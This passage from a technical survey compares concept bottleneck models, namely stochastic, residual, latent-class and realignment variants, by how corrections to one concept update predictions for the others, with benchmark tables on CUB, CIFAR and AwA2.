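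The target predictor receives the reported zeros and ones for the corrected concepts. The model uses the chosen scores only to update the other concepts.

### How this differs from exact conditioning

The rule treats the chosen score as if someone had observed it. Park objects that the model therefore conditions on a single guess instead of on what the person reported. Exact conditioning would consider every score that the first concept might have, weighted by how well it explains the report:

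$$p(\eta \mid x, c_S) \propto \mathcal{N}(\eta;\, \mu, \Sigma) \prod_{j \in S} p(c_j \mid \eta_j).$$

This distribution is not Gaussian and has no convenient formula, but with two concepts it is easy to compute numerically. The results below are for the same example. The probabilities average over the remaining uncertainty in the second score, so they differ slightly from the probabilities at that score's mean.

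| | Before the correction | Confidence-region rule | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first score | −1.00 | 1.58 | −0.41 |
| Mean of the second score | −0.50 | 1.56 | −0.03 |
| Probability of the second concept | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The rule raises the probability of the second concept by 41 percentage points, while the model's distribution justifies a rise of only about 10. A concept with a score of −1 is still present 27% of the time, so its presence is only weak evidence of a higher score. The rule instead picks a score near the upper end of the model's distribution.

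The rule differs most from exact conditioning when the person confirms what the model already expected. If the first mean is 3, the model already considers the concept about 95% likely. When the person confirms it, the rule still raises the first score by 2.576 and the second by 2.06, while exact conditioning would raise the second by about 0.05. With several corrections, the rule concentrates on the concepts that the model predicted worst, but with a single correction it always moves the score the full distance.

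We might therefore expect some correct reports to make other predictions worse. In Park's 2026 rerun, the SCBM's target accuracy fell after the first few corrections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The size of the problem depends on the variances and covariances a model learns, so the example doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

It isn't clear that the confidence region works better than simpler rules. In their experiments on CUB, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that it made corrections more effective than Koh's percentiles did, and that the exact confidence level hardly mattered. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, later compared four rules on the same dataset, including one that sets the score to match a probability very close to 0 or 1. The table gives the AUC of the target intervention curve, in percent.

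| SCBM version | Policy | Near-certain score | Confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Uncertainty | 96.71 | 96.30 |
| Global | Random | 90.85 | 89.63 |
| Per-input | Uncertainty | 96.46 | 96.64 |
| Per-input | Random | 92.34 | 92.04 |

The near-certain rule did better in three of the four cases. The confidence region gave somewhat more accurate concepts under the random policy, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best. The near-certain rule is also simpler, since it doesn't require solving an optimization problem for every image.

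### The original results

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the model on CUB, on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts labeled by CLIP, and on synthetic data with 100 concepts. They made the synthetic data by drawing the scores from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, setting each concept to 1 if its score was positive, and passing the scores through a random neural network to produce the inputs. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. Calibration error is the typical gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept is present.

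| Measure and dataset | Hard CBM | CEM | Global SCBM | Per-input SCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy, synthetic | 58.38 | 58.01 | 58.39 | 58.96 |
| Target accuracy, CUB | 67.72 | 69.60 | 68.19 | 69.87 |
| Target accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 69.73 | 72.24 | 70.74 | 71.66 |
| Calibration error, synthetic | 22.38 | 23.55 | 20.10 | 15.57 |
| Calibration error, CUB | 2.44 | 3.25 | 2.33 | 1.85 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

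Before any correction, the SCBMs are about as accurate as the other models. The per-input version beats the hard CBM by about two points on both image datasets, but the concept embedding model does equally well on CUB and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect leakage in the concept embedding model on CIFAR-10, because it predicts the concepts least accurately there but the targets most accurately.

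The SCBMs' probabilities are clearly more reliable than those of the hard CBM, particularly on CIFAR-10. This may be because SCBMs average over uncertain scores, rather than because they model covariances between concepts. Averaging moves a probability towards 0.5, as in the example, where the first concept's probability is 0.27 at the mean score but 0.30 on average. Networks are often overconfident, so this could improve calibration even if every covariance were zero. Training a version with variances but no covariances would show how much each contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

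The intervention curves are the main result. Under the uncertainty policy, both SCBMs improved much faster than the hard CBM and the concept embedding model, especially over the first few corrections. The comparison with the concept embedding model is somewhat unfair, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues left out the random corrections that normally prepare it for interventions. They wanted to avoid training any one model specifically for the test.

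Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested the random policy, under which calibration can't influence which concepts are corrected, and plotted both concept and target accuracy. When concepts are independent, random corrections raise concept accuracy linearly on average, because each correction can fix only its own concept. The SCBMs stayed ahead of the baselines in these tests. On CUB they started with almost the same concept accuracy as the hard CBM, so the corrections must have improved other concept predictions as well, and this kind of evidence is missing for Graph CBM.

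On CIFAR-10, the first random corrections made the SCBMs' concept predictions more accurate without a matching improvement in target accuracy, probably because CLIP's concept labels are noisy. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts also labeled by CLIP, the SCBMs still clearly outperformed the baselines under the uncertainty policy.

The global version responded slightly better to corrections than the per-input version only on the synthetic data, where a single covariance matrix generates all the scores. On the image datasets, the per-input version was better overall. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore recommend the per-input version by default, and the global one only when there is good reason to think the dependencies are the same for every input.

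### Reading the covariance matrix

The global version gives users a single table of relations for the whole dataset. Vandenhirtz and colleagues plot it for CUB as a grid of correlations between the 112 concepts, sorted by the kind of feature they describe. Before correcting a concept, a user can see which others the correction would change, and in which direction. They suggest that people could edit the entries, but leave this to future work. The per-input version, which they recommend by default, has a different matrix for each photograph, so it provides no such overview.

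The matrix contains correlations between concept scores. The concepts themselves are less strongly correlated, because each one still has a random element once its score is known. In the worked example, the scores have a correlation of 0.8, but the concepts have a correlation of only about 0.13. The matrix is also symmetric, so it can't show the direction of causation.

A Gaussian can only partly represent concepts that exclude each other. With a negative covariance, confirming that a wing is red lowers the score for black. But four scores can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If every pair has the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/3. Confirming one of four possible wing colors then lowers the scores of the other three by at most 0.86 standard deviations each, whereas the autoregressive CBM can learn to rule out all three. Vandenhirtz and colleagues argue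 that the Gaussian's simple linear dependencies are less prone to overfitting and easier to scale.

### Computational cost

A covariance matrix for $k$ concepts contains $k(k+1)/2$ separate numbers, which is 6,328 for the 112 bird concepts and 398,278 for the 892 concepts on CIFAR-100. The per-input version computes all of them for every image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues reduced the random draws from 100 to 10 on CIFAR-100 to save memory, and they list the matrix's quadratic growth with the number of concepts as a limitation.

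On CUB they found that an SCBM takes the same time per epoch as a hard CBM in both training and ordinary prediction. Most of that time probably goes to the image network, which the two models share. Park measured the concept layer alone, and there the difference is large:

| Number of concepts | Model | Weights | Training step | Correcting 10 concepts in 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard CBM | 25,700 | 5 ms | 0.8 ms |
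| 100 | Per-input SCBM | 1.3 million | 10 ms | 673 ms |
| 900 | Hard CBM | 231,000 | 6 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 900 | Per-input SCBM | 104 million | 68 ms | 1,189 ms |

Corrections are slow because the confidence region requires an optimization. A person working on one photograph would hardly notice a one-second delay, but the delays add up in experiments that correct every concept of every test image. The 104 million weights are a more serious obstacle.

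### Adding the distribution to a trained model

The post-hoc SCBM of Hoffmann and colleagues starts with a trained hard CBM. It uses the model's concept scores as the means $\mu(x)$, freezes the model, and trains only a new covariance module, with the same loss as an ordinary SCBM. Turning the module off restores the original predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that retraining might be prohibited for medical models that a regulator has already approved.

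They also tried a second training method to prepare the module for corrections. For each image, this method sets a random fifth of the concepts to their true values, updates the remaining scores, and then calculates the loss. It repeats this with 20 random selections per image and averages the losses.

The next table shows their results on CUB with a global covariance, in percent. All the AUCs use the near-certain rule for corrected scores.

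| Model | Target accuracy | AUC, uncertainty policy | AUC, random policy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.4 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 120 min |
| SCBM | 65.5 | 96.7 | 90.9 | 136 min |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 68.4 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 12 min |
| Post-hoc SCBM trained with corrections | 68.2 | 97.0 | 88.5 | 235 min |

Comparing the first and third rows is one of the cleaner tests of whether dependencies help. Both models have the same image network, mean scores and target predictor, so the added distribution accounts for the entire difference. Under the random policy, it raises average accuracy along the curve by 1.5 points, or by 2.0 points with a per-input covariance. The distribution adds variances as well as covariances, but variances alone would not let a correction spread to other concepts. The gain is modest, but it takes only 12 minutes of training.

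An SCBM trained from scratch still improves faster over the first few corrections, which matter most because few people would correct 20 concepts in one photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training works better. But the global SCBM in their experiments starts out about two points less accurate than the hard CBM, so joint training has a drawback here too.

Training the module with corrections gives the best average under the uncertainty policy, but under the random policy the module does worse than the hard CBM on both target and concept accuracy. The accompanying text contradicts these figures, saying that both post-hoc versions beat the hard CBM on target accuracy under the random policy. If the figures are right, the module learned updates that often make other predictions worse when the corrected concepts are chosen at random. This is surprising because its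 training also used random selections. However, training always corrected about 22 concepts at once, never just one or two. This version also takes longer to train than a complete SCBM. All these results come from one dataset, with three runs for each baseline.

### Adding variables for what the concepts miss

Modeling dependencies between concepts can't supply information that none of the concepts contain. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by keeping 22 of the 112 concepts in a bird dataset and nine of the 85 animal concepts in AwA2, such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". With the 22 bird concepts, a hard CBM identified the species correctly 47.9% of the time and an SCBM 49.0%, while an ordinary network without concepts reached 64.8%.

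Their residual SCBM adds 20 variables without names or annotations, called residuals. Training can use them for anything that helps to predict the target. Earlier models with a side channel did something similar, but correcting a concept left the side channel unchanged. The residual SCBM instead places concepts and residuals in one normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \eta_c \\ \eta_r \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu_c(x) \\ \mu_r(x) \end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{cc}(x) & \Sigma_{cr}(x) \\ \Sigma_{cr}(x)^\top & \Sigma_{rr}(x) \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

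Here $\eta_c$ contains the concept scores and $\eta_r$ the residual scores. The block $\Sigma_{cr}$ contains the covariances between the two groups, so correcting a concept can update the residuals with the same formula that updates other concepts. The model turns both groups of scores into zeros and ones and passes them to a linear target predictor.

The residuals could let the model predict the target without using its concepts. Eight binary variables are enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the model has 20. Marcou and colleagues therefore add a loss that replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, updates the residuals accordingly, and penalizes the model if it still predicts the wrong target.

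The table gives target accuracy before corrections, in percent, averaged over three runs. The second row is for a linear predictor that receives the true values of the available concepts.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear predictor with true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
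| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| SCBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With shortened concept lists, the residual SCBM recovers the accuracy that the hard CBM and SCBM lose. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it is much more accurate than the true concepts alone would allow, so much of its accuracy must come from the residuals. The concept embedding model matches it there but is 3.4 points less accurate on the shortened bird list. With complete lists, the residuals make little difference.

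The model also still responds to corrections. On the shortened bird list, its accuracy rises above 90% once a person has corrected all 22 concepts, compared with the 84.9% achievable from those concepts alone. It beats the concept embedding model when only a few concepts are corrected, but not when most are.

The extra loss seems to matter more than the shared covariance for making the model respond to concept corrections. Marcou and colleagues increased the number of residuals from 20 to 500 and trained the model with and without the loss. Without it, correcting concepts barely changed target accuracy, even though the model had a covariance through which corrections could reach the residuals. With it, the model responded about as well with 500 residuals as with 20. On the shortened bird list, the loss also raised accuracy before any corrections from 64.4% to 68.2%.

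The paper notes that the covariance between concepts and residuals, $\Sigma_{cr}$, could be small. The mean scores can already make concepts and residuals vary together across pictures, leaving little for the covariance to represent within a single picture. The paper doesn't report an experiment that keeps the extra loss but sets $\Sigma_{cr}$ to zero, which would test whether updating the residuals helps.

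On AwA2, the first corrections slightly reduced concept accuracy before further ones improved it. The ordinary SCBM showed a similar dip on the full list. Marcou and colleagues used Koh's percentiles for the corrected scores in both models, which can lower a score that was already very high. This may partly explain the dips, although they don't test it.

The residuals are hard to interpret. Marcou and colleagues plot the covariance between each residual and the nine named concepts for two animal photographs, and the patterns differ between the two. A user can see that correcting "stripes" would change a particular residual but cannot tell what that residual means.

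## A mixture of concept profiles: latent class models

The stochastic CBM can only approximate how a correction should change its other predictions. The latent class CBM, which Park released in November 2026, has a short, exact formula. It describes images with a limited number of typical concept combinations, such as "black wings and a black body", which Park calls concept profiles. Each profile belongs to a hidden class, and the model estimates the probability of each class from the image. A correction changes these probabilities, which in turn changes the predictions for the other concepts.

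### Hidden classes

Latent class models are an older statistical tool for finding groups in yes-or-no data, such as groups of patients with similar symptoms. They assume that the variables are independent within each class. Park illustrates this with photographs of faces. People who wear earrings are more likely to wear a necklace because both are typical of someone who has dressed up, not because one causes the other. Once we know that a person has dressed up, knowing whether they wear earrings doesn't help us predict whether they wear a necklace.

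With $K$ hidden classes, the probability of a complete set of concepts is

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{j} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}, \qquad p_{kj}(x) = \sigma\big(\mu_j(x) + b_{kj}\big).$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given the image, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ if the image belongs to class $k$. The network computes a score $\mu_j(x)$ for each concept, as in a standard CBM, and each class raises or lowers that score by an amount $b_{kj}$ that is the same for every image. With a single class, the concepts are independent given the image, as in a standard CBM.

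The latent class model can represent concepts that exclude each other, which the Gaussian can do only partly. With four classes, one for each possible wing color, confirming "red" rules out the other three colors.

Other patterns need far more classes. Suppose a blurred image leaves 20 concepts uncertain, and they form ten pairs, related within each pair but not between pairs. A Gaussian needs only ten covariances to represent this. A mixture needs a class for every combination, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ classes, while Park's experiments use at most 200. With enough classes, the model can represent any distribution over binary concepts, but the number required may be too large to train.

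### Updating the classes

When a person reveals the true values $c_S$ of some concepts, the model first calculates how probable those values are in each class:

$$L_k = \prod_{j \in S} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}.$$

Bayes' rule then gives new class probabilities, and averaging over the classes gives new probabilities for the concepts that are still unknown:

$$\pi_k(x, c_S) = \frac{\pi_k(x)\,L_k}{\sum_{l} \pi_l(x)\,L_l}, \qquad p(c_j = 1 \mid x, c_S) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x, c_S)\, p_{kj}(x).$$

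The profiles stay the same, and only the weights of the classes change.

Suppose there are two equally likely classes. In the first, a yellow crown and a yellow belly each have probability 0.9, and in the second, each has probability 0.1. Before any correction, the probability of a yellow belly is 0.5. If a person confirms the yellow crown, the weights of the two classes become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a yellow belly rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

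Suppose the model also includes a yellow throat, with the same two probabilities. If the person confirms both the crown and the belly, the weight of the first class rises to 0.99 and the probability of a yellow throat to 0.89. If the person confirms the crown but says the belly is not yellow, the two answers cancel out and the probability of a yellow throat returns to 0.5. The order of the answers makes no difference, because the model only multiplies their probabilities. The autoregressive CBM needs importance sampling whenever someone corrects a later concept before an earlier one.

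The update is small when the person confirms something the model already predicted with high probability. If the first class starts with a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5, confirming the crown raises the probability of a yellow belly only from 0.892 to 0.899. The update also depends on how clearly the picture shows the other concept. If the belly is visibly white and its score is 5 lower than in the first example, confirming the crown raises the probability of a yellow belly from about 0.03 to 0.05.

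The update is exact under the model's own distribution, but it can still be wrong if the profiles are wrong. The target prediction is still an estimate, because the model draws ten random concept vectors per class and averages the results. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) also makes exact updates, but does so by converting a causal graph into a network of sums and products on which exact inference is fast.

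### Training and cost

The loss has three terms. The first measures the error on the target. The second is the exact negative log probability of the annotated concepts, which the SCBM can only estimate. The third trains the target predictor on the true concept values, so that it works well once a person has corrected many concepts. The third term matters a good deal when comparing this model with others.

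Models with many classes train poorly from a random start. Park therefore first groups the training images by their concept labels alone, then starts training from the resulting profiles.

A ten-class model avoids most of the SCBM's overhead. With 900 concepts, its concept layer has 243,000 weights, about 5% more than a hard CBM's. Correcting ten concepts in 512 images takes 2.8 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the SCBM. A training step takes 11 milliseconds, about twice as long as for the hard CBM but a sixth as long as for the SCBM.

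These measurements cover only the model with 10 classes, the smallest of the three numbers Park considered for the main experiments (10, 50 and 200). The update would still be fast with 200 classes, but the model would need 2,000 random concept vectors per image instead of 100 to predict the target.

### Comparison with hard and stochastic CBMs

Park retrained the hard CBM and both versions of the SCBM with the same image networks as the new model. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of the target intervention curve under the uncertainty policy.

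| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 70.75 | 95.98 | 81.91 | 45.15 |
| Global SCBM | 74.94 | 97.55 | 82.54 | 47.58 |
| Per-input SCBM | 74.82 | 97.96 | 82.97 | 48.45 |
| Latent class CBM | 76.90 | 99.31 | 84.45 | 51.03 |

The rerun supports the main finding of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, because both SCBMs respond better to corrections than the hard CBM on all four datasets. The latent class CBM does better still, even on the synthetic data, whose concepts come from Gaussian scores that depend largely on ten shared factors. The synthetic results vary by three to four points between runs, partly because each run generates new data.

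The largest difference on CUB does not show in the averages, because every model is almost perfect once a person has corrected most of the 112 concepts. After five corrections, the latent class CBM identifies 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.5% for the SCBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM. Before any correction, the three are much closer, at 72.4%, 69.9% and 67.3%. CUB suits the latent class CBM unusually well, since birds of a species share their concept labels and 200 profiles could cover every species.

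Before corrections, the latent class CBM was only 0.1 to 0.6 points more accurate than the best SCBM on the other three datasets. However, its concept probabilities were more reliable. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the per-input SCBM and 5.2 for the hard CBM. Part of its advantage in the table could therefore come from a better choice of which concepts to ask about.

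To check this, Park also corrected concepts in random order on the synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10, and the latent class CBM again had the highest AUC on all three. It also came first under a third policy, which selects the concept whose value is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the target.

On CIFAR-10, that third policy raised the hard CBM's AUC to 83.3%, slightly above the 83.0% that the per-input SCBM reached with the uncertainty policy. Choosing better questions therefore helped about as much as modeling dependencies with a Gaussian. Shin and colleagues had similarly found that choosing concepts by their expected effect on the target worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs.

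### Why the stochastic CBM first gets worse on CIFAR

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the SCBM's target accuracy drops after the first few corrections, while the latent class CBM's rises steadily. The drop is clearest when concepts are corrected in random order. On CIFAR-10, the per-input SCBM's accuracy falls from about 71% to 67.4% after five random corrections.

Park blames the SCBM's confidence-region rule, which can change the other predictions much more than the new information justifies, as in the earlier two-concept example. The change is largest when the model is very uncertain about the first concepts a person corrects. Later corrections replace more of these predictions with true values, so accuracy recovers.

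The noisy CLIP labels that Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspected can't by themselves explain the drop, because the latent class CBM learned from the same labels and didn't show it. Park's explanation doesn't fully fit either, because concept accuracy rose in the original experiments, and it should have fallen if the updates often pushed concepts in the wrong direction.

The two models also differ in other ways, including the extra loss on true concepts. A direct test would replace only the update rule of a trained SCBM with a slow but accurate estimate of exact conditioning. Park doesn't report such a test.

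### How much the classes contribute

The extra loss accounts for much of the latent class CBM's lead on CIFAR-10. Park trained three models with and without it and measured the AUC under the uncertainty policy:

| Model | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.89 | 82.89 |
| Per-input SCBM | 82.95 | 83.97 |
| Latent class CBM | 82.68 | 84.47 |

In the main comparison, only the latent class CBM uses this loss, and it leads the per-input SCBM by 1.5 points. When both use it, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points, and when neither does, the SCBM is slightly ahead. Exact conditioning therefore seems to help less on CIFAR-10 than the main results suggest. The same comparison would be useful on CUB and CIFAR-100, where the leads are larger or there are more concepts, but it isn't available.

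Changing the number of latent classes tests more directly whether dependencies help. With one class, the model has the same network, losses and target predictor but treats the concepts as independent. The evaluation of Graph CBM lacked this kind of control. In the next table, the AUC for CIFAR-100 covers only the first 100 of 892 corrections.

| Classes | CIFAR-10: before corrections | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-100: before corrections | CIFAR-100: AUC |
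|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.20 | 83.01 | 35.82 | 44.84 |
| 10 | 70.81 | 84.01 | 38.57 | 48.94 |
| 50 | 70.26 | 83.99 | 38.90 | 50.74 |
| 200 | 71.24 | 84.48 | 40.15 | 51.17 |

Going from one class to ten raises the AUC by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10. Adding classes beyond ten brings smaller gains, and on CIFAR-10 the AUC hardly differs between 10 and 50 classes.

On CIFAR-100, the AUC rises by more than the accuracy before corrections does, so the classes must also make corrections more effective. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rises by less, and the gain could come mostly from better initial predictions, although any advantage should shrink towards the end of the curve, when few concepts are left to predict.

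The one-class model may be at a slight disadvantage because Park kept the settings chosen for the full model. A separately tuned hard CBM was 38.0% accurate on CIFAR-100 before corrections, close to the ten-class model's 38.6%, but its AUC was 45.2%, compared with 48.9% for the ten-class model. Tuning therefore explains little of the difference in how the models respond to corrections, though the hard CBM also lacked the extra loss.

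### Reading the classes

The classes are unnamed, but some are easy to recognize. In a model trained on CUB, one class contains mostly Brewer's blackbirds, along with rusty blackbirds, an American crow and a groove-billed ani. These birds come from different families but are all uniformly black. Another class contains several gulls and the Laysan albatross, which has a similar white body and dark back. When an image falls into such a class, the user can see which species the model might confuse and look for a feature that separates them.

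The target predictor is a single linear layer, so a user can also see how much each concept contributed to the answer. For a rose-breasted grosbeak, the strongest evidence was that its belly and breast were not one solid color. Park shows only a few classes, all from one trained model, so it isn't clear how many of the others are as easy to interpret.

### Adding latent classes to a concept embedding model

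The same mixture can replace the independent concept probabilities in a CEM without changing the rest of the model. Correcting the crown then changes the class probabilities, the probability of a yellow belly, and finally the belly's vector.

Park found that this raised the AUC from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB, from 79.1% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy before corrections improved by 1.6 points on CUB and 3.6 on CIFAR-10, and fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100, a drop within the variation between runs.

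These gains are much larger than those over the hard CBM, probably because the baseline is weak. Park trained the CEM without its usual random corrections, and on CUB it responded to interventions much less well than a hard CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found that training with these corrections makes the CEM significantly more responsive. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), a CEM with further training for interventions beat the ordinary CEM under every policy tested. Latent classes might improve these better-trained models too, but probably not by twelve points on CUB.

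### When the person is sometimes wrong

The experiments so far assume that every correction is right. To relax this, Park flipped each answer with a probability of 10% or 20% and compared two ways of using the answers. The first takes every answer at face value. The second allows for an error rate $\varepsilon$, which in the latent class CBM means replacing $p_{kj}$ in the update with the probability that a person would answer "present":

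$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{kj}(x) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big).$$

In the two-class example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this probability is 0.74 in the first class and 0.26 in the second. A report of a yellow crown raises the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.69 instead of 0.82. If several other answers point to the second class, one wrong answer barely changes the class probabilities.

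In the next table, each cell gives the AUC with answers taken at face value, then with an allowance for errors.

| Model | CUB, 10% wrong | CUB, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 92.9 → 83.4 | 83.0 → 75.5 | 66.6 → 74.6 |
| Per-input SCBM | 94.2 → 91.1 | 82.7 → 84.0 | 67.1 → 76.9 |
| Latent class CBM | 95.9 → 97.4 | 82.3 → 93.7 | 67.3 → 78.5 |

When 20% of the answers on CUB are wrong but treated as correct, the latent class CBM loses its advantage and does slightly worse than the hard CBM. A wrong answer affects only one concept in a hard CBM, but in the latent class CBM it also distorts the predictions for other concepts. On CIFAR-10, all three models do worse on average than before any correction.

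Allowing for errors raises the latent class CBM's AUC on CUB from 82.3% to 93.7%. The hard CBM gets worse on CUB because it can allow for errors only by replacing each reported 1 with 0.8. If it had already predicted a concept from the image with probability 0.99, a correct confirmation lowers that probability to 0.8.

The method worked well partly because Park gave it the true error rate and made the errors independent. Real mistakes may be concentrated on the hardest concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of fictional robots, in which concepts such as foot shape determine the robot's type. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. A standard CBM got 42% of the gain from perfect answers when it used the expert's answers, but only 11% when it used the language model's.

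The difference came from a single concept, whether the robot had knees. This concept needed correcting most often, and the language model did no better than chance on it. A method that assumes a 20% error rate for every concept would give those answers far too much weight.

Noisy concept labels in the training data can make the problem worse. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even a few wrong corrections cause a marked additional loss of accuracy in models trained on such labels.

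### When concept labels are missing

A latent class CBM can learn from images with incomplete annotations by leaving the missing concepts out of the product for each class. Park removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels at random, and the model still came first in most comparisons. The exceptions all occurred with 70% of the labels removed. In that setting, its accuracy on CUB before corrections was 65.6%, about the same as the hard CBM's 65.5% and below the per-input SCBM's 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, its AUC fell to 45.3%, below both SCBMs and only about a point above the hard CBM.

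A second experiment used a frozen CLIP image encoder and random corrections, and kept as few as 3% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the latent class CBM was slightly more accurate than the hard CBM before corrections, at 87.9% against 87.4%. After 50 corrections, the hard CBM rose to 88.5%, while the latent class CBM fell to 87.5%.

When labels are scarce, relations between concepts are likely to become hard to learn before the individual concepts do, because learning a relation requires images with labels for both concepts. If 3% of labels remain, each concept still has about 1,350 labels among the 45,000 training images, but only about 40 images have labels for both concepts in a given pair. A hard CBM doesn't need to learn these relations, so the shortage should affect it less.

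On CIFAR-100, the label-free CBM had the highest accuracy before corrections when 10% or fewer of the labels remained. With 3%, it reached 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for the latent class CBM. It lost this lead as corrections were added.

### When true values make a label-free model worse

The label-free CBM became less accurate as concepts were revealed, even with complete labels. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.1% after 10 random corrections and to 77.8% after 50. The accuracy of the latent class CBM, with the same kind of image encoder and binary labels from CLIP, rose from 87.7% to 89.9% after 50 corrections. On CIFAR-100, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%.

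Park traced this to leakage by retraining the models with each image's concept information replaced by that of a random other image. The concepts then carried no information about the image, so the accuracy of a model that relied on their meaning should have dropped to chance (1% on CIFAR-100). The latent class and hard CBMs did drop to chance, but the label-free CBM still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the right concepts. Its target predictor evidently derives the class from the exact activations, which a correction overwrites.

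Skirzyński and colleagues found the same problem independently. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, correcting up to two concepts lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0% but raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 73.6%. In a single run on 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

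They also replaced models' concept activations with the models' own predictions, rounded to present or absent. This adds no new information, and it left a standard CBM's accuracy on the robots unchanged. In a label-free CBM with concepts labeled by CLIP, it reduced accuracy on the affected images by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 when the supplied values were true. With two other automatically chosen concept lists, the model's own predictions and the true values reduced accuracy equally, by 7.8 points on one list and 5.2 on the other. Most of the loss therefore came from overwriting the activations, whether or not the new values were right.

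## Adding a module that updates the other concepts after a correction

Latent classes and jointly trained Gaussians require training a new model. Concept realignment instead leaves the existing concept predictor unchanged and adds a small network that revises the other predictions when a person corrects one. Singhi, Kim and colleagues proposed the method in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) because CBMs often need many corrections per image, which they attribute to treating concepts independently. They report that realignment significantly reduces the number of corrections needed to reach a given concept or target accuracy on standard image benchmarks.

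### How realignment works

The module sits between the concept predictor and the target predictor. After a person corrects the concepts in $S$, a module of this kind takes the corrected values $c_S$ and the model's predictions for the other concepts, and computes new probabilities for those others:

$$\tilde c_{\text{rest}} = u_\theta(\hat c_{\text{rest}},\, c_S,\, S).$$

The simplest way to train such a network uses the annotated training images. For each image, one picks a random set $S$, replaces the predictions for $S$ with the annotations, and penalizes the network for its errors on the rest:

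$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ -\sum_{j \notin S} \big( c_j \log \tilde c_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-\tilde c_j) \big) \Big].$$

The output that minimizes this loss is the conditional probability $p(c_j = 1 \mid \hat c_{\text{rest}}, c_S)$. Suppose that in many blurred pictures the model gives a yellow crown and a yellow belly a probability of 0.5 each. If 45% of those birds have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only the crown and 5% have only the belly, then 90% of the birds with a yellow crown also have a yellow belly. After someone confirms the crown, the best output for the belly is therefore 0.9. Unlike the Gaussian and the mixture, the network can learn this without a formula for the joint distribution of all the concepts.

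The module loses information by working from concept predictions instead of the image. A belly color might get a probability of 0.5 because a branch hides the belly, or because poor light makes every color on the bird uncertain. Confirming the crown color is more informative about the belly in the second case, because it helps show how the light has affected the colors. A network that receives only the concept predictions can't distinguish the two cases unless another prediction differs.

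The module's answers may also contradict one another. In the blurred pictures, confirming the belly should raise the crown's probability to 0.9, just as confirming the crown raises the belly's, because both updates follow from the same 45% of birds. A network could output 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, whereas a latent class CBM computes both from a single distribution.

A module added to a finished model also usually has few mistakes to learn from, because the concept predictor has fitted its training images closely. The predictor makes more mistakes on new images, and possibly different ones. Training the module on held-out images, or with errors inserted on purpose, would prepare it better for these.

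### Combining it with policies and base models

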